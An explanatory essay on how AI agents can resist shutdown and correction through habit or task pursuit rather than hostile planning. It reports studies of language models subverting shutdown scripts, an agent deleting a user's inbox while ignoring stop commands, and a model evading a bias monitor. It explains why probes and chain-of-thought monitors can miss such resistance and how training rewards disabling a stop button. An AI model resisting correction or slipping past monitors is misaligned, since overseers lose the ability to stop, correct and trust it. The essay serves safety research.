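# Resistance to oversight in AI models without explicit adversarial reasoning

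## What does it mean for an AI model to oppose oversight without reasoning against it?

Oversight of an AI model means watching, evaluating, stopping or changing it. For example, developers test models before release, read records of their work, interrupt them when something goes wrong and retrain them when they find a fault. The overseers are the people who do this, or the automated systems that do it for them. A model could obstruct oversight without planning to, either through a learned habit or in the course of completing a task. Much of the AI safety literature on obstruction concerns a different case, usually a model that understands what its overseers are about to do and plans against them.

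Suppose three AI agents (language models that run programs and use tools) are each halfway through compiling a report from a company's files. Each receives a message telling it to stop work and run the shutdown script, but all three ignore the message and open the next file.

Three AI agents writing a report could each ignore a shutdown message for a different reason, and an observer would see the same behaviour. The *hostile agent* ignores it to defeat its supervisors, and would do so even if it had no report to write. The *task-driven agent* has nothing against its supervisors, but a shutdown would stop it from finishing the report, so it treats the shutdown as an obstacle, like a full disk or a missing password. The *habitual agent* often received such messages in training, and the runs that scored well were the ones in which it kept working. It now keeps working whenever such a message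 appears, and no step in its processing concerns the message's consequences.

A *correction* is any act of oversight that changes what a model does or is, such as stopping, overriding or retraining it. *Resistance* is behaviour that makes a correction less likely or less effective, whatever the cause, and the term does not imply blame. By this definition, all three agents resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a sceptical review of the arguments about switching AI systems off, Thorstad (2026) accepts that the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances.

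*Corrigibility* is the property of accepting correction and not obstructing it. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the term its standard meaning in 2015. Under their definition, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats, a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives that rational agents have to resist. Soares and colleagues also set four conditions, which Thorstad lists. The system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves.

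Later accounts broaden or narrow this idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses a broader sense, in which a corrigible system helps keep its developers and users informed and in control. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) asks that a system's goals allow changes requested through designated channels, which presumably leaves it free to ignore a stop message from a stranger. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

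The habitual agent is hard to classify. It plainly fails Thornley's requirement to shut down, but it is much less clear that it also *tries to prevent* anything, since nothing in it is directed at prevention. The incentives that Soares and colleagues had in mind belong to an agent that stands to lose something by being stopped. That describes the task-driven agent well but hardly applies to the habitual one. Comparing three agents with identical behaviour shows how accounts of corrigibility differ on whether behaviour, incentives or reasoning should define it.

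*Adversarial reasoning* distinguishes the three, and the phrase has two senses. In the wide sense, it is processing that represents a coming correction and selects an action because it would prevent the correction, whatever the further purpose. In the narrow sense, it is processing that aims to defeat the overseer as such, not merely to finish a task.

| | Hostile agent | Task-driven agent | Habitual agent |
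|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrigible, judged by behaviour | No | No | No |
| Adversarial reasoning, wide sense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial reasoning, narrow sense | Yes | No | No |

Much of the disagreement concerns agents that resist shutdown in order to finish a task. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen language models and found that several sometimes actively subvert a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined one model in a similar set-up and attributed the model's resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the primary goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt gave shutdown priority. These findings can both be right. Readers who use "adversarial" in the wide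 sense would apply it to a model that acts against its own shutdown, while those who use the narrow sense would see confusion about instructions in the same transcript.

### A ladder borrowed from the study of animals

Researchers studying animal behaviour faced a similar problem with deception, because many animals mislead others but few seem to intend to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a hierarchy of deception from a 1986 book on the subject edited by Mitchell and Thompson.

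*Passive* deception is the lowest level. A stick insect's body fools predators, and the insect can't turn this off. *Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but as an instinct or a learned response: an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without considering that its owner will think it needs to urinate. The original framework puts inborn and learned responses on separate levels. Smith and colleagues merge them because there is no obvious line between the two in a language model. Their machine example is a model that other researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. *Tactical* deception, the highest level, is an action taken because of its effect on another's mental state. A poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to respond in a certain way, and would play differently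 if they expected a different response.

The ladder used for deception also applies fairly well to resistance. Resistance is passive when the way a system is built makes it hard to correct regardless of what it is doing, as with an agent that reads new messages only between tasks. The habitual agent's resistance is conditioned. The hostile agent and the task-driven agent both resist tactically, since each acts because of the effect its action has on the correction.

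Unlike deception, however, resistance doesn't require a victim with beliefs. An agent can tactically resist a shutdown script, which has no beliefs, without modelling anyone's mind. The top rung of the ladder therefore requires less here than it did in the poker game. The ladder also doesn't capture the difference between the narrow and the wide sense, because it separates habit from planning without specifying what the plan is for.

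Real cases can be hard to place on any rung. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone. An incident database entry, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), describes the agent as ignoring her commands despite repeated attempts to stop it remotely, which sounds like defiance. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, instead attributes the failure to the size of the full inbox, which was too large for the guardrail prompts that had worked on a small test list. He also mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens a long working history to fit a model's input, and an instruction can drop out in the process. His account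 shows no sign of hostility or of a trained habit. If the case belongs on the ladder at all, the passive rung seems the best guess.

### Telling a habit from a plan

The wide sense of adversarial reasoning turns on the word "because", and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give that word an exact meaning. On their definition an agent intends an outcome if the following holds: were some other action certain to produce the same outcome, that other action would be just as good for the agent. Simplified a little, the condition is

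$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

Here π is the policy the agent follows (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ is another policy it could have followed, and U is its utility. The right-hand side holds the outcomes Y fixed at the values they would have had under π. If this makes π̂ at least as good as π, producing those outcomes was the reason for choosing π. The full definition also limits Y to particular circumstances and requires that Y include no superfluous outcomes.

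Suppose a finished report is worth 1 to the task-driven agent, and disobeying a message subtracts 0.1. Ignoring the stop message yields 0.9 and obeying it yields 0, so the agent ignores it. If the agent were certain to keep running whatever it did, obeying would yield 1 and ignoring the message would still yield 0.9, so it would obey. The agent therefore ignored the message in order to keep running. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. The robot intends to stay on as a means of getting the coffee.

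The side effects of an action are not intended, even when they are foreseen. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money may know that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car, but he does not intend to destroy it. Likewise, an agent that deletes old logs to free disk space could destroy records an auditor needed without intending to. This is resistance to oversight, but it does not involve adversarial reasoning in either sense.

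Researchers cannot observe an agent's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, which secures the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. One of their cases comes from *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and is adjusted so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward depends on what the system did, so it does not distinguish between the possible reasons for doing it. In the video game CoinRun, the aim is to collect a coin, which by default lies at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. This showed that getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, although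 nobody could have known this during training.

The same method pulls the three agents apart:

- Assure the agent that another system will finish the report. The task-driven agent now stops. The hostile agent and the habitual agent carry on.
- Disconnect the shutdown script, and let the agent know. The hostile agent and the task-driven agent lose their reason to ignore the message. The habitual agent ignores it anyway.
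- Keep the shutdown and reword the message until it no longer resembles the ones from training. This time only the habitual agent stops.

Smith and colleagues propose a similar experiment for the dog at the door. If the dog keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, that suggests the whining is a conditioned response.

Behavioural tests of intent are harder to interpret with language models, because the experimenter usually changes the circumstances by changing the text, and the new text can itself trigger a habitual response. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user bomb-making. It seems far more likely that the extra sentence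 triggered a refusal. The test matches the underlying definition of intent only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation, which a model acting from habit does not do.

### What a monitor can read

Overseers would rather monitor a model while it works than run a series of experiments on every suspicious action. A monitor can check two main places.

One is the model's internal state. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, differ from one input to the next, whereas the model's weights, which govern the computation, ordinarily change only in training. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect activations *h* from examples they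 have labelled honest or deceptive, then fit the probe's own weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive ones. What the probe learns depends on what those examples have in common.

The other place to look is the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read it for signs of a plan. Smith and colleagues consider a clearly stated intent to deceive good evidence of deception, and observe that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. They caution that the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

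In principle, both methods could detect the hostile agent's thoughts. Detecting the task-driven agent depends largely on what the monitor's designers told it to look for. The agent might write in its chain of thought that it will skip the script because a shutdown would interrupt the report. A search for plans to avoid shutdown would catch this, but a search for ill will towards the overseer would not. The habitual agent might write only that the next file is due, which would be accurate. A monitor that looks for hostile thoughts can miss this agent because it has none. Smith and colleagues raise the same possibility for deception, where a detector that worked perfectly on the strategic kind might miss reflexive responses. By default, they expect the lower kinds to run on separate, specialised mechanisms with no common signature.

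Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model may already have done something close to opposing oversight without reasoning against it. The model learned by reinforcement to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model decided each case from the summary. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model began to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor let it through. The monitor failed whether the model was planning to conceal the bias or had only learned a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow training environment, but they want further investigation before anyone settles on that explanation.

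They nevertheless exclude reflexive deception from their detector's scope, arguing that developers can measure such behaviour from the outside and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to subvert the measurement. The habitual agent would not try to hide from a test, but the test would have to include the kind of message that triggers the behaviour.

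## When does a model represent something explicitly?

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled the designer of a chess program complaining to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that, although the rival program represented a good deal explicitly, nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

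Someone who watches the habitual agent ignore stop messages may likewise say that it wants to keep running, and this description will often predict what it does next. Whether examining the agent's internals could confirm the description depends on whether the agent represents that goal explicitly or tacitly. An *explicit representation* is a distinct internal state that has a particular content and that the rest of the system uses as having that content. A *tacit representation* is content that describes how the system works as a whole but that no single state stores.

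### Information without a representation

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, begins his analysis of Dennett's story by warning that a goal absent from a program may still appear when the program runs. A program might have a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece under certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually hold early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running system will regularly construct the goal of deploying the queen, although the programmer never wrote that goal down. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, but it matters for language models because their weights play roughly the part of the program and their activations are what the running system constructs. Even if a search of the weights found nothing about avoiding shutdown, the model could still construct a plan to avoid shutdown when a particular message arrived.

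Cummins then assumes that the chess system never constructs such a goal, and asks how it could still contain the information. One possibility is that the information lies in the order in which the system does things. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it hasn't recorded this anywhere. Cummins calls such information *control-implicit*. The order in which a chess program considers moves could likewise lead it to bring its queen out early. It might consider the low-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Similarly, the agent that reads new messages only between tasks delays every correction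 because of its order of operations, and none of its internal states represents this.

Information can also lie partly in a system's surroundings. Cummins calls this *domain-implicit* information. Directions to his house that consist of left turns, right turns and counts of houses never state where he lives, so working out the location requires following them or tracing them on a map. A chess program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. The program would then bring its queen out early, which Cummins observes is the opponent's goal but still a flaw in the program. An AI agent that reconnects whenever it loses its network connection is harmless in most offices, but it resists shutdown in an office where administrators stop agents by disconnecting them. Inspecting the model would not reveal this, however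 good the tools, because the explanation depends partly on how the office works.

The habitual agent most resembles a system that carries out a rule without representing it. A chess program could contain an instruction to deploy the queen whenever it is early in the game. The running system would represent the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game had just begun, but it would only execute the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches without representing a rule about stretching. Cummins therefore denies that the system *believes* it should deploy its queen early, although the programmer presumably did. He argues that a system knows or believes something only if a representation of it exists in the running system, can be used as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence.

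On this account, the habitual agent probably has a state that represents the stop message, because the message could not trigger the habit unless the agent registered it. But the agent need not have a state that represents the rule leading from the message to opening the next file.

Cummins also describes how reasoning can turn into a rule of this kind. A novice appliance repairer believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that the plug needs checking. An expert just checks the plug, which is faster and leads to different mistakes. Similarly, early in training, a model could conceivably reason its way to ignoring stop messages, and later ignore them without that reasoning. An investigator who examined only the finished model would not find the belief that once produced the behaviour.

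### Is it a belief anyway?

Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in the right relation to an internal representation with that meaning. He allowed for tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which most people hold without considering it. But he insisted that a mental state can cause something only if it involves an explicit representation. Dennett's chess program looks like a counterexample. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard reply, which distinguishes representations from the rules for manipulating them. Fodor's theory requires a rule to be explicitly represented only if the system consults it. The chess program never consults a rule about its queen, just as people rarely consult the laws of logic when they draw a conclusion. Fodor and Dennett could therefore agree on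 every fact about how the program works and still disagree about whether it has the belief.

Thormann finds the same division in current arguments about language models in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. *Representationalists* say that a belief is an internal representation that plays a certain role, such as tracking the truth. *Interpretationists* say that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it best explains or predicts what we observe. Some interpretationists consider only behaviour, while others also consider the system's internal computations.

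The interpretationist view is useful to an overseer who has to decide now whether to leave an agent in charge of its own shutdown script. By assuming that the agent wants to keep running, the overseer may be able to predict its behaviour long before anyone understands the mechanism. But a language model's behaviour is often too unstable to fit a consistent set of beliefs and desires. Thormann also notes the suggestion that such attitudes belong to a character the model is playing and not to the model itself.

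Representationalism gives interpretability researchers something definite to look for, and even Dennett saw merit in it as a research strategy. His *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) recommends trying the boldest and simplest theory first to see where it leads. He compares this to the early assumption that genes are discrete units written in DNA. That assumption was too simple, but biologists could hardly have discovered its faults without first adopting it. If the search for explicit beliefs fails in a similarly instructive way, researchers can fall back on treating belief as a useful way of speaking.

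Thormann proposes weaker notions, "g-belief" and "g-desire", that both camps might accept. Roughly, a system has a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* if the two states together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* when *p* is true. It must also be possible to change either state separately and thereby change the behaviour. A thermostat just about qualifies, since its measured and target temperatures can vary independently. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight response does not qualify.

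By this standard, the task-driven agent has g-beliefs and g-desires about its shutdown, since a change in either can make it stop resisting. The habitual agent's response to a stop message is more like the alarm call. An interpretationist should also hesitate to say that the habitual agent wants to keep running, because that description stops predicting its behaviour once somebody rewords the message. The two views of belief therefore disagree less about these agents than one might expect from the argument over Dennett's program.

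### Four ways a description can fit a mechanism

Even if a description such as "it is trying to avoid shutdown" fits a model's behaviour, an investigator still has to find out what in the mechanism corresponds to it. There are at least four possibilities.

In the simplest case of explicit representation, a single variable in the model matches what is represented. In some language models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that reliably triggers refusal. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer, and the activations can lie more or less far along it. An investigator can then measure this one quantity instead of claiming that the model has decided to refuse. If trying to avoid shutdown worked like this, a probe would be the natural way to detect it.

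The description might instead correspond to a combination of simpler states. The task-driven agent may represent that the message calls for a shutdown, that a shutdown would leave the report unfinished, and that skipping the script would prevent the shutdown. A cooperative agent could represent all three and still run the script. A detector would have to respond to how these states combine, since none of them indicates resistance by itself.

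A model could also hold several copies of the same content. It might compute one fact in slightly different ways depending on the question's wording. An investigator who disabled one copy and saw no change in the behaviour might wrongly conclude that the fact played no part in it.

The hardest possibility is a pattern in a model's behaviour that no part of the model represents. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. A small arrangement of cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. The rules contain nothing about gliders and no cell stores one, but someone who knows about gliders can predict where this one will be in a hundred steps. Resistance to oversight could also be real and predictable without having its own component, in which case an investigator who looked for that component would be searching for something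 that does not exist.

### Does every concept have its own feature?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how often the simple case holds. Olah's *What is a Linear Representation?* traces the idea that directions are the meaningful units of a network back to early work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such results to the claim that networks store *features*, such as the presence of a cat in a picture, as directions in their activations.

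The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent many interesting features this way. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If the strong hypothesis were true, a safety team could in principle list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Lewis Smith, who later co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, argued against it in an essay and has since said he should have been a bit more confident.

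One argument against the view that all of a system's knowledge is explicit is that it leads to an infinite regress. A chess program may contain an explicit model of the board, but choosing a move on the internal board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every step required the program to look up another representation of what to do, it would never move. Some part of it must therefore act without looking anything up, and the knowledge that part uses is tacit. A network's knowledge of how knights move might consist only of many circuits that together produce legal knight moves. The argument shows that any system must have some tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show which knowledge is tacit.

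AlphaZero, a chess system that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, may prefer one move to another because its search found that the first leads to better positions many moves later. We can read the network's evaluation of each position and the final choice, but the reason for the choice is spread across the whole search. Language models have no built-in search of this kind, so the example shows only that a system can make a strategic decision without storing its reason in any one place.

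A catalogue of features can also miss explicit states. A network may need a counter that records how many times a procedure has repeated, even though the count corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. Researchers who interpret directions by collecting the texts that activate them most strongly might not recognise the counter. A longer catalogue isn't necessarily better. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, but a large enough dictionary could list all nine coloured shapes separately and hide how the network combines colour and shape.

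Those who look for features reply that the search keeps succeeding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as "remarkably useful" for understanding language models. It also addresses the worry that a network has far more concepts than neurons. For a layer with *d* neurons and *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once, it asks how large *d* must be for a linear readout to recover the features. Up to constants that depend on the permitted error, the smallest sufficient *d* satisfies

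$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m$$

The number of neurons needed depends on the total number of features only through a logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons. It depends much more strongly on *k*, the number of features active at the same time, since doubling *k* roughly quadruples the neurons needed. The result shows that a layer can represent a very large set of features, but not that trained networks represent everything they know this way.

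Some counterexamples to the linear hypothesis are still explicit representations. For example, researchers have found representations arranged in circles, which need more than one direction. These are explicit if the rest of the network uses their circular structure.

The critics seem right about the strong hypothesis, and the successes are good evidence for the weak one. Which hypothesis matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If a feature representing shutdown evasion is active whenever an agent skips the shutdown script, that is informative even if most of the network is not understood. But someone who wants a guarantee that the agent will not resist shutdown needs the strong hypothesis to be true, because otherwise the agent could have a tendency to resist that no feature represents.

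### Ten small pushes

A toy calculation shows how a tendency can be strong without having a part of its own. An agent has received a stop message and will either continue or stop. Its *log-odds* of continuing, *L*, are the logarithm of the probability of continuing divided by the probability of stopping. They start at −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of continuing. Ten heuristics then add 0.4 each. One responds to an unopened file on the list, another to a report that lacks an ending, another to the success of the previous step, and the rest are equally mundane. With *n* of them active,

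$$L = -2 + 0.4n, \qquad P(\text{continue}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

All ten heuristics together raise *L* to +2 and the chance of continuing to 88%. Removing one lowers *L* to 1.6 and the chance to 83%. Removing five lowers the chance to 50%, and it returns to 12% only when all ten are removed.

An investigator who switched the heuristics off one at a time would see a drop of about 5 percentage points for each. These drops add up to about 49 points, but switching off all ten together would produce a drop of 76. The single tests understate the total because the other nine heuristics keep the agent near the top of the curve, where it is flat. An investigator who pursued only components that changed the outcome by at least 10 points would miss all ten. A single mechanism that added 4 to the log-odds would produce the same behaviour but be far easier to find, because removing it would lower the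 chance from 88% to 12%. Real models could lie anywhere between these extremes, and only measurements of how networks store habits can show where.

The agent must choose one action, so the ten contributions have to be combined, and a single number near the output is their sum. An investigator could record the activations there over many runs, note whether the agent continued, and fit a probe whose score closely follows *L*. The probe could then predict, just before the agent acted, that it would continue. It might also help prevent the behaviour, since subtracting 4 from *L* would bring the chance of continuing back down to 12%.

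None of this would reveal a reason involving the overseer, because the toy agent has no such reason. The hostile agent's log-odds of continuing could have exactly the same value. A probe this close to the output detects that the agent is about to ignore the message, but not why. To tell the two agents apart, an investigator would have to look earlier in the computation, at what raised the sum.

### Decodable, used and adversarial

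A report that a probe has found resistance inside a model could mean that the information is *decodable* (a classifier can recover it from the activations), that the model *uses* it in choosing what to do, or that it has *adversarial content* (it concerns a correction and a way of preventing it). These claims are easy to confuse, but some can be true of a state when others are not.

| What the state stands for | Decodable? | Used in choosing the action? | Adversarial content? |
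|---|---|---|---|
| A stop message has arrived (habitual agent) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total log-odds of continuing (toy agent) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robot in a story disables its off switch (agent summarising the story) | Yes | No | Yes |
| This script would stop the agent, so skip it (task-driven agent) | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row describes adversarial reasoning in the wide sense. Content alone does not make a representation adversarial reasoning. The agent summarising the story has to represent the robot's plan, and a probe trained to recognise such plans might well respond, but the agent would still run its own shutdown script.

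Decodability is the easiest claim to test, but also the easiest to misread. Researchers often look for a model's beliefs by training probes on true and false statements. Thormann notes that a successful probe may have detected something that correlates with truth in the examples, such as social acceptability. A failed probe is also ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that linear *accessibility*, where a linear readout can recover a feature, is a stronger condition than linear *representation*. A network might therefore store a feature as a direction even though a linear probe can't separate it from everything else in the layer.

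Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. Thormann discusses an experiment in which Yang and colleagues instructed language models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. When models capable of lying were told to lie, their late-layer activations for true statements came to resemble those for false statements in honest runs, and vice versa. Replacing these activations with ones from honest runs made the models answer honestly, so the lies depended on the replaced activations. But those activations might encode little more than the answer the model was about to give, like the log-odds in the toy example. Thormann concludes that it is still unclear whether the models lied because they represented the effect on a listener's beliefs.

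He suggests testing this with probes like those other researchers have trained to recover what a character in a story believes and whether the belief is true. An investigator could look for a similar representation of the listener coming to hold a false belief, and check whether it is active at the end of a deceptive answer. If disrupting it made the model worse at deceiving, that would be evidence that the model had been using it to deceive.

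A version of this test for resistance could begin by training a probe on stories in which somebody tries to switch off a machine, so that it learns to tell whether the attempt will succeed. The investigator would check whether the same state is active when an agent skips its own shutdown script, then alter the state to represent a shutdown that cannot happen. The task-driven agent should now run the script, because it no longer expects to lose the report, while the habitual agent should keep skipping it. However, a task-driven agent might also keep skipping the script if it had a second copy of the representation that the investigator missed, so unchanged behavior would not prove that an agent is habitual.

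## How can training produce resistance to correction as a by-product?

An agent can learn to resist correction without anyone rewarding resistance. Suppose that interruptions reduce an agent's reward, that its behaviour varies between runs, and that some variations happen to make interruptions rarer. Runs with those variations will score better on average, so training will reinforce them. This *selection argument* holds even if nothing in the agent represents an overseer or a shutdown.

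According to a better-known argument, *instrumental convergence*, self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals that count against self-preservation, such as respect for human preferences. His reply doesn't apply directly to selection, which can act on a system with no goals, but a similar one does. The training reward might include a penalty for avoiding correction, and a large enough penalty would make selection favour agents that accept correction.

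### A route and a detour

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps, so it earns 6. But half the time a supervisor stops the agent after 2 steps, and the run ends with a score of −2. A longer route takes 6 steps and crosses a switch that disables the supervisor's stop button, so it always earns 4. The average scores are

$$V_{\text{direct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(10-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 2, \qquad V_{\text{detour}} = 10 - 6 = 4$$

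An agent that tries both routes many times and compares the average results will learn to take the detour. The averages don't record why some of the direct runs went badly. A patch of mud that trapped the agent half the time would produce the same averages, and the agent would learn to walk around it too.

Many learning systems don't keep averages and instead adjust the probability of each choice a little after every run. In a simple version, the reward that follows a choice determines how far the log-odds of that choice move. If *p* is the current probability of taking the detour and α sets the size of the adjustments, the average change in the log-odds per run is

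$$\Delta L = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,(V_{\text{detour}} - V_{\text{direct}})$$

If α is 0.1 and we ignore chance variation, an agent that starts out taking the detour 10% of the time will take it 90% of the time after about 130 runs. The 2-point difference between the averages is the only cause of this change.

If the supervisor stops a fraction *q* of the direct runs, the direct route averages 6 − 8*q* points, which is less than the detour's 4 only when *q* is above a quarter. Selection also doesn't inherently favour staying switched on. If the goal were worth 1 point instead of 10, finishing by the direct route would score −3 and an early stop −2, so the agent would do best to let the supervisor stop it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent can sometimes collect more reward by bringing about its own shutdown.

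Leaving the stopped runs out of the average makes the direct route score 6 and win, but this remedy works only if the learner compares averages. A cruder learner that strengthened each route by its total reward would still end up taking the detour, because more of those runs count. In 100 runs split evenly between the routes, the 25 direct runs that finish earn 150 points in total, while the 50 detours earn 200. Discarding stopped runs can also make interruptions attractive, since an agent on a failing run could get itself stopped so that the failure isn't counted.

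### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, which requires that an agent not learn to avoid future interruptions when people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard technical treatment. In its example, a warehouse robot can earn a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Carrying boxes therefore averages only 0.5 per attempt, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

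The robot is resisting correction by staying in the part of the warehouse where nobody interrupts it, even though it hasn't touched its off switch. An observer would probably conclude that it was good at sorting boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward for the task is correct and ask how to keep the interruptions from distorting what the robot learns. Discarding interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own, they warn. Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When the button takes effect, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, in place of its usual one. In a simplified notation, the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s* is

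$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the agent's usual policy, *I*(*s*) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. θ has to start below 1 but can approach 1 as the agent learns, because an agent that always stopped at the same place would never find out what lay beyond it. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, the policy it learns tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

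Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two classic algorithms that estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Both revise an estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of the next action, but they disagree about which next action to use. Leaving out the discount that both normally apply to later rewards, their targets are

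$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

After two steps along the direct route, the agent in the earlier example can expect 8 more points if it carries on and 0 if the supervisor stops it. Q-learning values this position at 8 because it uses the value of the best available action, even when the supervisor has just forced a different one. Subtracting 2 points for the steps already taken gives the direct route a value of 6, so the agent ignores the detour. Sarsa uses the action the agent performed, so it values the position at 4, the average of 8 and 0. This reduces the direct route's value to 2, and the agent learns to take the detour and disable the stop.

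Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's usual policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for these two algorithms assume that there are a finite number of situations and that the agent keeps revisiting each one. They cover only long-run behavior, so they do not rule out resistance earlier in training.

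An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it also has a practical drawback. It has no reason to prepare for an interruption, even one that happens at two o'clock every morning, when its owners might want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open. They also say it is unclear whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this way. This uncertainty matters for language models because their reinforcement learning usually adjusts the policy directly.

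### The off-switch test

Leike and colleagues designed a small maze that poses this problem. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, with a limit of 100 steps. The way to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the run ends. The frozen agent keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. Gallego (2026), who uses the same maze in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the route over the button takes 12 steps and scores 38.

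A frozen agent ends up with −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, and pressing the button raises the average by 67 points. Pressing it would still improve the average score if the interruption struck in only 3% of runs. The incentive is this strong because the agent keeps losing points for time while it is frozen. Ending the run at the moment of interruption would have made the incentive much weaker.

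Leike and colleagues trained two agents that were recent at the time. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but this result depended on which move it recorded when it was interrupted. The interruption overrode the agent's move, so the environment performed "up" although the agent had proposed "left". The researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move that took place. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left often leaves an agent stuck, and it would have treated the interruption as part of the maze.

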